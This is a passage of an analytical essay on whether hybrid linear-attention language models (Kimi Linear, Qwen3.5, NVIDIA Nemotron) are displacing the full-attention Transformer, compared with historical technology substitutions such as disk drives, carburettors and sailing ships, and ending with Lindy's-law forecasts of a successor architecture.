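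| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Delta Attention hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi: MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| Kimi: mean of 14 short-text tests | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Kimi: mean of long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen: MMLU-Pro | 37.6 | 42.8 | – |
| Qwen: mean of nine tests | 49.9 | 53.8 | – |

The Kimi Delta Attention hybrid won 13 of the 14 short-text tests against full attention and tied the other, which is hard to attribute to chance if the tests are even roughly independent. But Gated DeltaNet's lead over full attention was half a point in the Kimi Team's tests and almost four points in the Qwen team's. The teams used different tests and amounts of training, and their full-attention baselines may also have differed in quality.

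The Qwen comparison may have put its full-attention baseline at a disadvantage. The team also trained a hybrid in which three quarters of the layers could attend only to the last 128 tokens, and it beat full attention by 1.3 points. A full-attention layer can learn to ignore earlier tokens, so the restriction should not help unless the settings or the short training suited the hybrids better. The team built all three models on the design of Qwen3.5, which is a hybrid. The 2021 Google study probably had the opposite bias, towards the standard Transformer.

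The Kimi Team also ran a more careful scaling experiment with five sizes of model. It searched for good settings for the full-attention models, then trained the hybrids with the same settings. If anything, this set-up favoured full attention, but the hybrids still needed less computation to reach the same loss.

The long-text results are less secure. *Kimi Linear* leaves out position encoding in its attention layers and relies on the linear layers to track word order. When the team restored a standard position encoding, the mean long-text score fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below that of full attention. The hybrid's lead on long texts therefore depends on leaving out the encoding, and the team could easily have chosen to keep it. The Qwen team tried the same omission and found little difference in initial training, but after later training the model was much more likely to keep writing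 without stopping, so the team kept the encoding.

Networks without any full attention have also done well on loss. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared Transformers with xLSTMs of 80 million to 7 billion weights. They found that the xLSTM scaled at least as well and that its advantage grew with the length of the text. The team also developed the xLSTM, so the result is not independent. Matching Transformers on loss also doesn't guarantee good recall, since Mamba had done so while failing to look up phone numbers.

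### Choosing the ratio

The Kimi Team also varied the proportion of layers, using smaller models with equal computation and the same settings. These are the perplexities on text unlike the training data:

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The best ratio of replacement layers to attention layers is three to one. One to one is almost as good, and the team preferred three to one mainly because the model runs more efficiently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams arrived at three to one independently. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every ratio between one and seven came within 0.05 of the best result in this experiment, and later teams could have read the earlier papers. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model has six Mamba-2 layers per attention layer and also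 works.

A small design choice mattered as much as the change of architecture. Each linear layer ends in an output gate, and replacing the function inside that gate with another common one raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.81. Using full attention in every layer raised it less, to 5.77. A team that had picked the other gate function, which Gated DeltaNet uses, might have concluded that hybrids were slightly worse than Transformers.

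Linear attention became competitive through a series of modest refinements: fading, the delta rule, both together, then separate rates of fading. A forecaster would have learned more from these gains than from gains in the Transformer. The gains from modifying the Transformer at a fixed size had been small since at least 2021, so they cannot explain why hybrids spread in 2025 and 2026.

A more likely reason for the timing is that models had begun to produce much longer texts. The Kimi Team says its work was motivated by agents and reasoning models, which process and generate long sequences of intermediate steps, and for which attention had become a central bottleneck. *Kimi Linear* processed its input no faster than the full-attention model below about 16,000 tokens, but it was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million.

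### MiniMax's return to full attention

In the same month that *Kimi Linear* appeared, another Chinese company, MiniMax, returned to full attention. Its previous flagship model was a hybrid, but its new one, M2, has 230 billion weights and uses full attention in all 62 layers. Users asked why the company had switched back.

In *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax (2025) said that it was still working on alternatives, but that in a real industrial system efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it definitively beats full attention. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* gives the more specific reason that, in MiniMax's tests, the efficient methods damaged multi-hop reasoning, the ability to connect several clues scattered across a long document.

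This fits the known weakness of fixed-size memories, and short tests would miss this kind of failure. None of the nine tests in the Qwen comparison measures recall from long documents. The Kimi Team did test long texts, on which the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored a point below full attention despite leading on short ones. MiniMax's experience and the Kimi Team's results are compatible if the outcome depends on which linear layer a team uses and how well the team trains it.

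Some readers took the decision as proof that efficient attention had no future. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected that MiniMax had not said this. His team builds hybrids, so he had an interest in the answer, but MiniMax's next move supports him. The company announced that M3 would use sparse attention, in which each position attends to only a selection of the earlier ones.

Hybrid models also require engineering work that benchmark scores don't measure. *Kimi Linear* states that the new layers need no changes to existing software for storing and scheduling requests. Moonshot released a much larger model with these layers in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) acknowledges that they posed new challenges for prefix caching, and the company wrote new code to handle them. Prefix caching saves the work done on a text's opening so that later requests with the same opening can reuse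 it. With full attention, a system can reuse the stored keys and values up to any word, but a recurrent layer overwrites its earlier states, so the system can resume only from points where it saved a copy.

### From a quarter of the layers to none

According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 is essentially an enlarged version of *Kimi Linear* and has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. It has 2.8 trillion weights and appeared nine months after the smaller model. By contrast, recurrent networks still used as large a share of Google's inference chips in early 2020 as they had before the Transformer was invented.

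Moonshot estimates that K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. This figure covers several changes, including more experts, new connections between layers and better data, so the contribution of the linear layers is unknown.

Other companies have adopted similar designs. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use three Gated DeltaNet layers per full-attention layer, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses Kimi Delta Attention, and so does a model with 80 billion weights that Yandex trained from scratch and described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). NVIDIA has extended its Mamba-2 hybrids to 550 billion weights. It reports these speeds for generating text:

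| NVIDIA hybrid | Compared with | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion weights | GPT-OSS-120B | up to 2.2 times |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | GLM-5.1, 754 billion | 5.9 times |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 4.8 times |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1.6 times |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120 billion | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 2.3 times |
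| Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120 billion | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion | 1.9 times |

The first figure comes from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and the last two from *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). All of them compare complete systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the architecture. For the Ultra comparison, NVIDIA ran its own model on its own software and the competing models on different software. Still, Ultra activates more weights per token than any of the three models it was compared with, which should make it slower, and its speed lead is smallest over the one that is also a hybrid. By October 2026, NVIDIA was comparing its newest model's speed with that of two other hybrids.

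A hybrid with one full-attention layer in four can be at most about four times as fast as a Transformer at reading very long texts, because the remaining attention layers take nearly all the time. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, speeds up those layers too. It starts training with full attention in a quarter of its layers, then switches them to sparse attention. A small network called an indexer averages the keys of neighbouring tokens into blocks and scores each block against the current query. The layer then attends only to tokens in the highest-scoring blocks. At a million tokens, this made the attention operation 7.6 times as fast for reading and 4.9 times as fast for writing.

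Moonshot did much the same in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. Its 24 attention layers now attend to at most 2,048 earlier tokens at each step, or about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text. The selection can change at the next step, so the model has to keep all the earlier tokens in memory.

| Model | Date | Recurrent or linear layers | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
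| Nemotron-H, 8 billion weights | April 2025 | 86% | 14% | – |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 75% | 25% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | – | 100% | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 74% | 26% | – |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 75% | – | 25% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 74% | – | 26% |

The percentages exclude separate feed-forward layers. Based on these figures, one could date the overtaking to October 2025, when a hybrid first clearly beat full attention in a controlled comparison, to July 2026, when one of the largest open models used linear attention in most of its layers, or to November 2026, when its successor had no full attention left. One could also argue that no overtaking has happened, because a quarter of the layers still select and weigh individual words much as the 2017 Transformer did.

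*What Broke & Why* reports that removing the linear layers from Qwen3.5 multiplies its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. This comparison does not show which kind of layer matters more, because the model has three times as many linear layers and removing either kind ruins it.

Hybrids also spread without meeting Jones's condition that a new architecture must be "crushingly" better. They were zero to four points more accurate. A company that replaces only some layers can keep its data, feed-forward layers, most of its training methods and much of its software, so a moderate saving on long texts may be enough to justify the change.

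### What is known about closed models

All these designs are public because the companies release the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell the strongest models, keep theirs closed and have not published layer-by-layer descriptions of the current ones. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style model" and declined to describe the architecture further. Google's figure that Transformers account for 74 per cent of AI-chip training use in 2026 suggests that it has not abandoned them, but that figure could include hybrids.

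This makes claims about which architecture leads hard to check. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-Transformers among the top ten models on each major benchmark. For closed models, such a count depends on what the companies disclose. When K3 came out in July 2026, it ranked above every closed model on WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of coding ability, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. K3 is a hybrid, but nobody outside the companies can be sure that the models it beat had full attention in every layer. Moonshot itself says that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall.

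### The Rush–Frankle wager

A 2022 bet between Sasha Rush, then at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard and MosaicML, depends on this question. The proposition, as worded in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that on 1 January 2027 the best results on most language benchmarks will still come from a "Transformer-like" model. Frankle bet that this would be true and Rush that it would not.

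The wording does not define "Transformer-like". One Manifold user asked Rush whether mixtures of experts count as Transformers. The user reported that Rush said they do, as long as the experts themselves are Transformers. This answer went against Rush's own side, which makes the report easier to believe. Another user asked whether Jamba counts, an early hybrid with seven Mamba layers per attention layer, and the discussion did not settle the question.

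Whether a hybrid counts as a Transformer could depend entirely on the definition. A separate market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts a model as a Transformer if attention layers pass most of the information between positions, and it counts linear attention as attention. By that rule, Kimi K3 is wholly a Transformer. If only the original kind of attention counted, K3 would not qualify, because only 24 of its 93 layers use it. NVIDIA's hybrids are harder to classify, because NVIDIA calls Mamba-2 a state space model while *Kimi Linear* calls it a typical linear attention.

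"Transformer-like" is a loose term, but in its ordinary sense it probably includes a model that keeps the Transformer's stack of layers, its feed-forward networks and some attention. On that reading, Frankle would win even if hybrids led every benchmark. For Rush to win, either the leading model would have to use hardly any attention, or the two men would have to agree that a model with three recurrent layers in every four is not Transformer-like. Closed models lead many benchmarks, so the two may have to settle the bet without knowing those models' architectures.

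Forecasters have favoured Frankle. In February 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 90 per cent for a similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave Frankle a 64 per cent chance of winning. The fall could reflect uncertainty about how the judges will rule as hybrids spread, rather than an expectation of a wholly new architecture.

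### Claims of a new architecture

A few companies say they have abandoned the Transformer, but have published results only for small models or narrow tasks. Sakana AI's Continuous Thought Machine (2025) gives each artificial neuron a short record of its own past signals and lets the network take many internal steps before it answers. Sakana tested it on problems such as classifying images and solving mazes, which reveal little about how well it would predict text.

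The company Pathway describes its BDH-CQ, published in August 2026, as "post-transformer". The model represents a puzzle as arrays of numbers and passes them through the same loop a set number of times, refining its answer each time. More loops take longer but need no more memory. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that the model, which has 150 million weights, solved almost 30 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of finding the rule behind coloured grids. OpenAI's small model GPT 5.6 Luna did slightly better at its lowest setting, at about 11 times the cost. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the Transformer's inventors, says he reproduced BDH-CQ's result.

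The score is far from a record, since OpenAI's o3 had already reached 87.5 per cent by Dubach's account. The cost saving is more interesting, but it is measured against a general language model, so part of it may come from the puzzle solver doing less. Pathway has yet to build a full language model on the design. It plans a version with 600 billion weights, 4,000 times as many as the one it tested. The lightweight convolution network in Tay and colleagues' study fell far behind the Transformer over a much smaller increase in size.

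## Image recognition, carburettors, sailing ships and disk drives

The idea that shrinking gains suggest a successor is coming is older than the Transformer. Richard Foster, a director at the consultancy McKinsey, set it out in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into improving it and got an S-shaped curve. Early effort brings little, because engineers are still learning the basics. Then gains come quickly, until near a physical limit each further unit of effort brings less. A new technology that works on a different principle starts with lower performance but has a higher limit, and it overtakes the old one after the old one's curve has flattened. Foster advised companies to estimate the limit and switch in time.

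A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

*P* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*E* − *E*₀)))

Here *P* is performance, *E* the total effort so far, *L* the limit, *k* the steepness and *E*₀ the effort at which performance reaches half the limit. The next unit of effort raises performance by about *kP*(1 − *P*/*L*). This gain is largest when performance is at half the limit and shrinks after that.

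Suppose one technology has a limit of 100 and another a limit of 200, with the same *k*. When both have reached 10, the second gains only about 6 per cent more per unit of effort, a difference too small to detect in most real data. When both have reached 80, the second gains three times as much. A forecaster can therefore estimate the limit from the curve only after it has bent a long way, and even then must assume that the technology follows a single S-curve.

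Foster's horizontal axis is effort, but nobody records how many person-years go into each neural architecture, so people plot results by date. A curve plotted by date also flattens when researchers lose interest.

### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the S-curve against the history of disk drives in a two-part paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). The first part deals with components, such as the heads that read and write data. Manufacturers ground the early heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and finer grinding let a drive store more data per square inch. Engineers at several companies thought ferrite was near its limit and began work on thin-film heads, made much like computer chips. IBM shipped a drive with thin-film heads in 1979. Fujitsu and Hitachi stayed with ferrite for years and used it to store far more data per square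 inch than IBM had.

The ferrite curve flattened at different heights in different companies, which a physical limit cannot explain. Christensen suggested that a forecast that a technology is maturing may itself cause the lack of progress, because a company that expects a plateau moves its engineers to other work. He also found that companies that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

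The second part concerns the layout of the whole drive, where the successful challengers were smaller drives. Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) compares typical models from 1981. An 8-inch drive, the kind minicomputer makers bought, held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte and found data in 30 milliseconds. A 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte and took 160 milliseconds. The smaller drive was worse by every measure that minicomputer makers used, and the 8-inch drive was still improving. But makers of desktop computers wanted a small, light drive that cost $2,000 in total instead of $3,000. They bought the 5.25-inch drives, whose capacity then grew faster than minicomputer users' needs until it met those needs too.

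A forecaster could not have predicted this from an S-curve of capacity in megabytes. They would have had to notice that a new group of buyers cared about physical size and total price.

### Fourteen technologies in four industries

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis thought the evidence for S-curves was scattered and partly circular. If people call a technology radical only after it has overtaken another, then every radical technology has overtaken another by definition. Their working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), examines performance data for 23 technologies. Their journal article, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), covers 14 from four industries. It separates technologies by the scientific principle they use, which an observer can identify before knowing which technology wins.

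| Industry | Technologies | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer storage | Magnetic, optical, magneto-optical | Data stored per unit of area |
| Monitors | Cathode-ray tube, liquid crystal, plasma, organic LED | Screen resolution |
| Desktop printers | Dot matrix, inkjet, laser, thermal | Print resolution |
| Data transfer | Metal cable, fibre optics, wireless | Speed |

The theory predicts that a new technology starts below the old one, follows one S-shaped path, crosses the old one's path once and stays above it. Most of the 14 technologies did not follow a single S. Their performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and then levelled off again, and the largest jumps tended to come after the longest flat periods. A single crossing was rare. Some pairs of technologies crossed more than once, others never crossed, and some new technologies outperformed the old ones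 from the start.

Sood and Tellis concluded that using the S-curve to predict a technology's performance is risky. A manager who sees a plateau and switches may abandon a technology shortly before its next jump.

These results show that plateaus are common in technologies that go on to improve, which weakens the case for treating a plateau as a warning. But part of the step pattern may come from the measures. Printer makers sold models with 300 dots per inch and then 600, so a plot of resolution has steps even if the engineering improved steadily. All four industries also make electronics, and their technologies differ from one another more than neural architectures do. In the 2005 article's terms, the change from an LSTM to a Transformer looks more like a new design within one technology, since engineers train both in much the same way on the same chips.

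### The Vision Transformer and the convolutional network's recovery

In image recognition, two neural architectures overtook each other several times within two years. Convolutional networks had led the field since 2012. They slide small filters across a picture, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

The Vision Transformer has to learn both from examples. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 squares, turned each square into a vector, added a code for its position and fed the sequence to an almost unmodified Transformer, as if the squares were words.

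The standard test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives some of the highest accuracies, most of them from models trained on extra images.

| Date | Network | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | NASNet | Convolutional | 82.7% |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt, trained on Instagram photos | Convolutional | 85.4% |
| June 2019 | ResNeXt with adjusted resolution | Convolutional | 86.4% |
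| Mid-2020 | EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student training | Convolutional | 88.4% |
| October 2020 | Vision Transformer, "huge" | Transformer | 88.55% |
| Early 2021 | EfficientNet-L2, Meta Pseudo Labels training | Convolutional | 90.2% |
| June 2021 | Vision Transformer, "giant" | Transformer | 90.45% |
| 2021 | CoAtNet | Hybrid | 90.88% |
| May 2022 | CoCa | Transformer | 91.0% |

Convolutional networks had cut their errors by a third in the three years before the Vision Transformer appeared, so their progress had not plateaued. The Vision Transformer then beat them by about a tenth of a point, but lost the lead within months. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network, regained it through a new training method, without any change to the network. The first version of that method was published in March 2020, before the Vision Transformer appeared, so it can hardly have been a response to it.

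The record has barely moved since 2022, but we can infer little about either architecture from that. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that about 6 per cent of the labels on ImageNet's test pictures are wrong.

As in translation, the challenger's larger advantage at first was that it needed less compute to train. A core-day in this table is one day of computing on one core of Google's third-generation AI chip.

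| Network | Accuracy | Training before the final adjustment to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-L, convolutional | 87.54% | 9,900 core-days |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 88.4% | 12,300 core-days |
| Vision Transformer, "large" | 87.76% | 680 core-days |
| Vision Transformer, "huge" | 88.55% | 2,500 core-days |

The "large" model beat BiT-L with about a fifteenth of the computation. But when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a range of both kinds of network themselves, the Vision Transformer reached the same accuracy with a quarter to a half of the computation. Most of the difference in the table therefore came from how each team trained its model.

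The lead also depended on data. Large Vision Transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, and pulled ahead only with a private Google collection of 300 million. Many readers concluded that the architecture needed enormous datasets. Two months later, *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) reported results for a medium-sized Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet alone, with stronger regularisation and more distorted copies of the pictures. It scored 81.8 per cent, against 77.9 for the same design in the original paper.

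Better training helped the incumbent too. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, originally scored about 76 per cent. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) raised that to 80.4 per cent with a modern training recipe and the same architecture.

Liu, Mao and colleagues went further in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022). They started from the same ResNet-50 and changed it step by step to resemble the Swin Transformer, a popular version of the Vision Transformer that restricts attention to small windows. New training methods raised accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent. Design changes, including larger filters, fewer activation functions and the Transformer's layer normalisation, then raised it to 82.0. A Swin Transformer of similar size, using a similar amount of computation, scored 81.3. The team called the result ConvNeXt and noted that researchers had already studied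 all of its components separately.

ConvNeXt's lead was narrower at larger model sizes. With 14 million extra training pictures, it scored 87.5 per cent and a Swin Transformer of equal size scored 87.3. RNMT+ had similarly caught up with the Transformer in translation by borrowing its methods.

Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind then compared the architectures at much larger budgets in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from early 2021, on about 4 billion pictures, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's fourth-generation chip. The loss fell along a regular curve as the budget grew. They compared their best result with published results for Vision Transformers and estimated how long those models would have taken to train on the same chip.

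| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+, convolutional | 90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G | 90.45% | 280,000 |

On this evidence the architectures are about equal, and the amount of computation and data matters more than the choice between them. But this test is weak. ImageNet has so many wrong labels that it can hardly separate two good models at 90 per cent accuracy, and it might not reveal a real difference on harder tasks. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained networks on a wider range of tasks, including finding objects and outlining them. Convolutional networks trained on large labelled collections still did best on most of the tasks.

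Developers chose the Vision Transformer for most new image-recognition projects, even though convolutional networks were no less accurate at equal computation. One reason is that the Vision Transformer turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, which a language model can process along with words, and companies can use the same software and chips for both. Convolutional networks are still used where computing power is scarce. For *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a Vision Transformer with 7 billion weights, then used it to train smaller networks, including several ConvNeXts.

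### The carburettor's last gasp

Carburettors also improved unusually fast while a challenger was replacing them, and economists have studied the reasons. A carburettor mixes fuel and air mechanically, using the low pressure of air rushing through a narrow passage to draw in petrol. Electronic fuel injection measures the petrol electronically and sprays it in. Chrysler offered the first production system in 1958 but soon dropped it as unreliable, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Electrojector and D-Jetronic*. Volkswagen introduced a better one, made by Bosch, for 1968 to meet American emissions standards.

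Fuel injection had largely replaced the carburettor in new cars by the late 1980s, thirty years after Chrysler's attempt at it (dstrohl, 2021, *How Long Did the Carburetor Hold Out Against Fuel Injection*). A new law on exhaust gases created the demand that revived the idea.

Daniel Snow, then at Harvard Business School, called the late burst of improvement a "last gasp" in a January 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article. As the strategy scholar Rita McGrath summarises the article, Snow found two causes other than urgent investment in the threatened technology, which is how managers tend to explain such bursts.

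The first is retreat. Customers whom the old technology serves badly switch first, so its average performance rises among those who stay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that carburettors give 30 miles per gallon in small cars and 20 in large ones, and that equal numbers of each are on sale. The average is 25. If manufacturers put fuel injection in all the large cars, the average for carburettors rises to 30, though no carburettor has improved. McGrath gives a real example from steel. As small mills took over the cheap end of the market, the big integrated mills were left with higher-margin products and their results improved, until the whole industry had to restructure.

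The second cause is borrowing, in which engineers improve the old technology with parts developed for the new one. Some late carburettors, for example, had an exhaust sensor and a small computer that adjusted the mixture.

Snow and Nathan Furr later studied all American carburettor makers from the late 1970s to 1992. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* reports that the makers' responses to fuel injection improved their products, delayed the change and helped many of the firms survive. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, firms that concentrated on carburettors improved them faster than they had before fuel injection arrived. These improvements, together with products that combined the two systems, slowed the adoption of fuel injection by about 25 per cent, or one year, and about 18 per cent of car models kept their carburettors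 for that extra year.

This account gives deliberate effort a larger role than Snow's article did. Both can be true, since borrowing also takes work, but they differ on how much an incumbent's managers can achieve by trying harder.

It is also hard to show that the threat caused the improvement. American fuel-economy standards took effect with the 1978 model year and oil prices rose sharply soon afterwards, so carmakers had strong reasons to save fuel even without competition from injection. Comparing firms in the same years helps, because they all faced the same prices and rules. But each firm chose its own strategy, and those with the most promising carburettors may have been the most likely to stick with them.

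Firms that only improved their carburettors ended up with better products but far fewer customers. Firms that built hybrids of the old and new technologies were more likely to survive and to switch successfully. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that building better hybrids also improved those firms' next-generation products. The companies now using linear attention in most of a Transformer's layers may be gaining similar experience.

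Neural networks allow a cleaner test of one of Snow's explanations, the retreat to easier tasks. Researchers scored RNMT+ and ConvNeXt on the same tests as their predecessors, so easier tasks cannot account for the gains, though borrowing and better training can. The older architectures really improved, and could have done so earlier if someone had combined the same methods.

The phrase "last gasp" implies that the incumbent dies. One of Snow's examples was the contest between two styles of processor, CISC (complex instructions) and RISC (simpler ones), but Intel's CISC processors still ran most personal computers and servers more than a decade after his article. Furr and Snow (2012) allow for this in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, arguing that a burst of improvement can either give an incumbent false hope or push the challenger out, so an observer can't tell from the burst which will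 happen.

### Did steam improve the sailing ship?

An older name for such a revival is the sailing-ship effect, after the claim that nineteenth-century shipbuilders greatly improved sailing ships in response to the threat from steam. Foster used a late example, the *Thomas W. Lawson*, a seven-masted steel schooner launched in Massachusetts in 1902. Steam winches let a crew of fewer than 20 handle its sails, but it was slow to manoeuvre and was wrecked off the Isles of Scilly in 1907.

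The ship is an example of borrowing. Sailing ships also retreated to long routes, because early steamers burned so much coal that on long voyages it took up much of the cargo space. Steamers took over the short routes first, while sailing ships went on carrying bulky goods such as grain and nitrate across the oceans.

Historians dispute whether competition from steam made sail improve faster. Sailing ships also gained from growing trade, iron and steel hulls and better charts of the winds, which would have helped them even without competition. John Howells reviewed the standard examples in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (2002) and concluded that nobody had accurately identified the effect. In *The “sailing ship effect”*, Mendonça (2013) used quantitative evidence and a review of maritime history, and found no sign of the effect in sailing ships. Later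 modelling of the average size of British ships found that sail had some influence on steam, but steam had none on sail.

De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) disagree. In *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, they report a new statistical analysis of the contest, which lasted about sixty years, and find the effect. Both kinds of ship grew larger and faster for most of that time, and two series that rise together can look connected in one model and unconnected in another. The case is therefore too uncertain to count as evidence that a threat causes improvement. It still counts against the simple S-curve, because nobody in the dispute denies that sailing ships were improving during the decades when they were losing.

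### An incumbent can speed up before it loses

Contrary to Foster's rule, the carburettor, the convolutional network and RNMT+ suggest that an incumbent's gains can speed up just before most users abandon it. This pattern isn't universal, since disk drives and the Penn Treebank show others, and it applies more to adoption than to a challenger's first win. In most cases, the speed-up came after the challenger had already shown what it could do.

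If incumbents often improve quickly in their last years, a plateau is less likely shortly before an overtaking than a list of stagnant technologies suggests. That lowers the likelihood ratio a forecaster of adoption should give a plateau, and the ratio could fall below 1. A sudden speed-up in the incumbent's progress doesn't reliably signal an overtaking either. Carmakers also tested turbine engines, which attracted much excitement but never replaced the engines already in use, and no rival material has so far displaced silicon in mainstream chips.

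Engineers sometimes look for a successor to a technology while it is still doing well. The historian Edward Constant called the reason for this a presumptive anomaly, a calculation that the current technology will fail under future conditions. His main example is the jet engine. In the 1930s piston engines were still gaining power quickly, but aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound. A few engineers began work on turbojets for that reason, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. *Technological paradigms, sailing-ship effect, presumptive anomaly* (De Liso, 2026) treats this idea as the opposite of the sailing-ship effect, because it explains why people seek an alternative to a technology that works perfectly and can still improve.

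People could have reasoned the same way about recurrent networks, whose step-by-step training was bound to waste more capacity as processors did more work in parallel. The calculation would have shown the problem, but not which architecture would solve it or when.

### Why some substitutions take decades

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor examine what determines how quickly new technologies replace old ones. They use evidence from 1972 to 2009 on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto chips. Some generations of these machines became dominant within a few years, while others took far longer or never reached mass production.

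The machines' performance alone did not explain the difference. A machine that uses shorter-wavelength light can draw finer lines, but it is of little use until other companies supply suitable light sources, masks and light-sensitive coatings. Better masks and coatings can also extend the life of the old machines. Adner and Kapoor therefore ask whether the other products that the challenger needs are ready, and how much the incumbent can still gain from improvements in the products around it.

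| | Incumbent has little left to gain | Incumbent has much left to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's supporting products are ready | Fast substitution | Gradual substitution, with both in use for a long time |
| Challenger's supporting products are missing | Little change for years, then fast substitution | Slowest substitution |

*Right Tech, Wrong Time* (2016), an article for managers, gives high-definition television as an example of the lower left cell. The sets worked years before broadcasters had the cameras, programmes and transmission standards to make them worth buying. Ordinary television looked secure meanwhile, but it had not improved, and it disappeared quickly once those were in place. The bar code, by contrast, belongs in the lower right cell. The radio tags that could replace it lacked cheap chips and common standards, while better computer systems made bar codes more useful.

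When a dominant architecture plateaus, a new one may thus replace it quickly or not for years, depending on factors that the dominant architecture's performance curve doesn't show. By this account, the Transformer was well placed in 2017 because it ran well on processors that laboratories already owned, and translation companies already had the text to train it. Mamba needed special code before it could compete, while FlashAttention made the Transformer more efficient on long texts.

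The framework is easier to apply in hindsight, because using it to forecast requires judging how much an incumbent can still gain. Experts in the industry that Adner and Kapoor studied had repeatedly misjudged this. Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995) describes how engineers kept predicting that optical lithography was about to reach its physical limit, and each time better lenses, better coatings and changes in what chipmakers needed moved the limit further away.

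## Forecasts of the next change of architecture

Most people who predict a successor to the Transformer give neither a date nor a probability, but in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates a 25 per cent chance of another advance as large as the Transformer within three years. He was responding to the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a human) needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away. His estimate uses only the Transformer's age, so a forecaster can take it as a baseline and ask how much a plateau should change it.

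### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. To turn it into a probability, suppose the Transformer will lead for *T* years in all and has led for *t* years so far. Someone who knows nothing else has no reason to think that today falls early or late in that span, so the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The Transformer lasts at least *s* more years if *T* is at least *t* + *s*, which is the same as *t*/*T* being at most *t*/(*t* + *s*). Therefore

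P(no successor for *s* more years) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

Alexander counts nine years since 2017, which gives these results:

| Years from now | Chance of a successor by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
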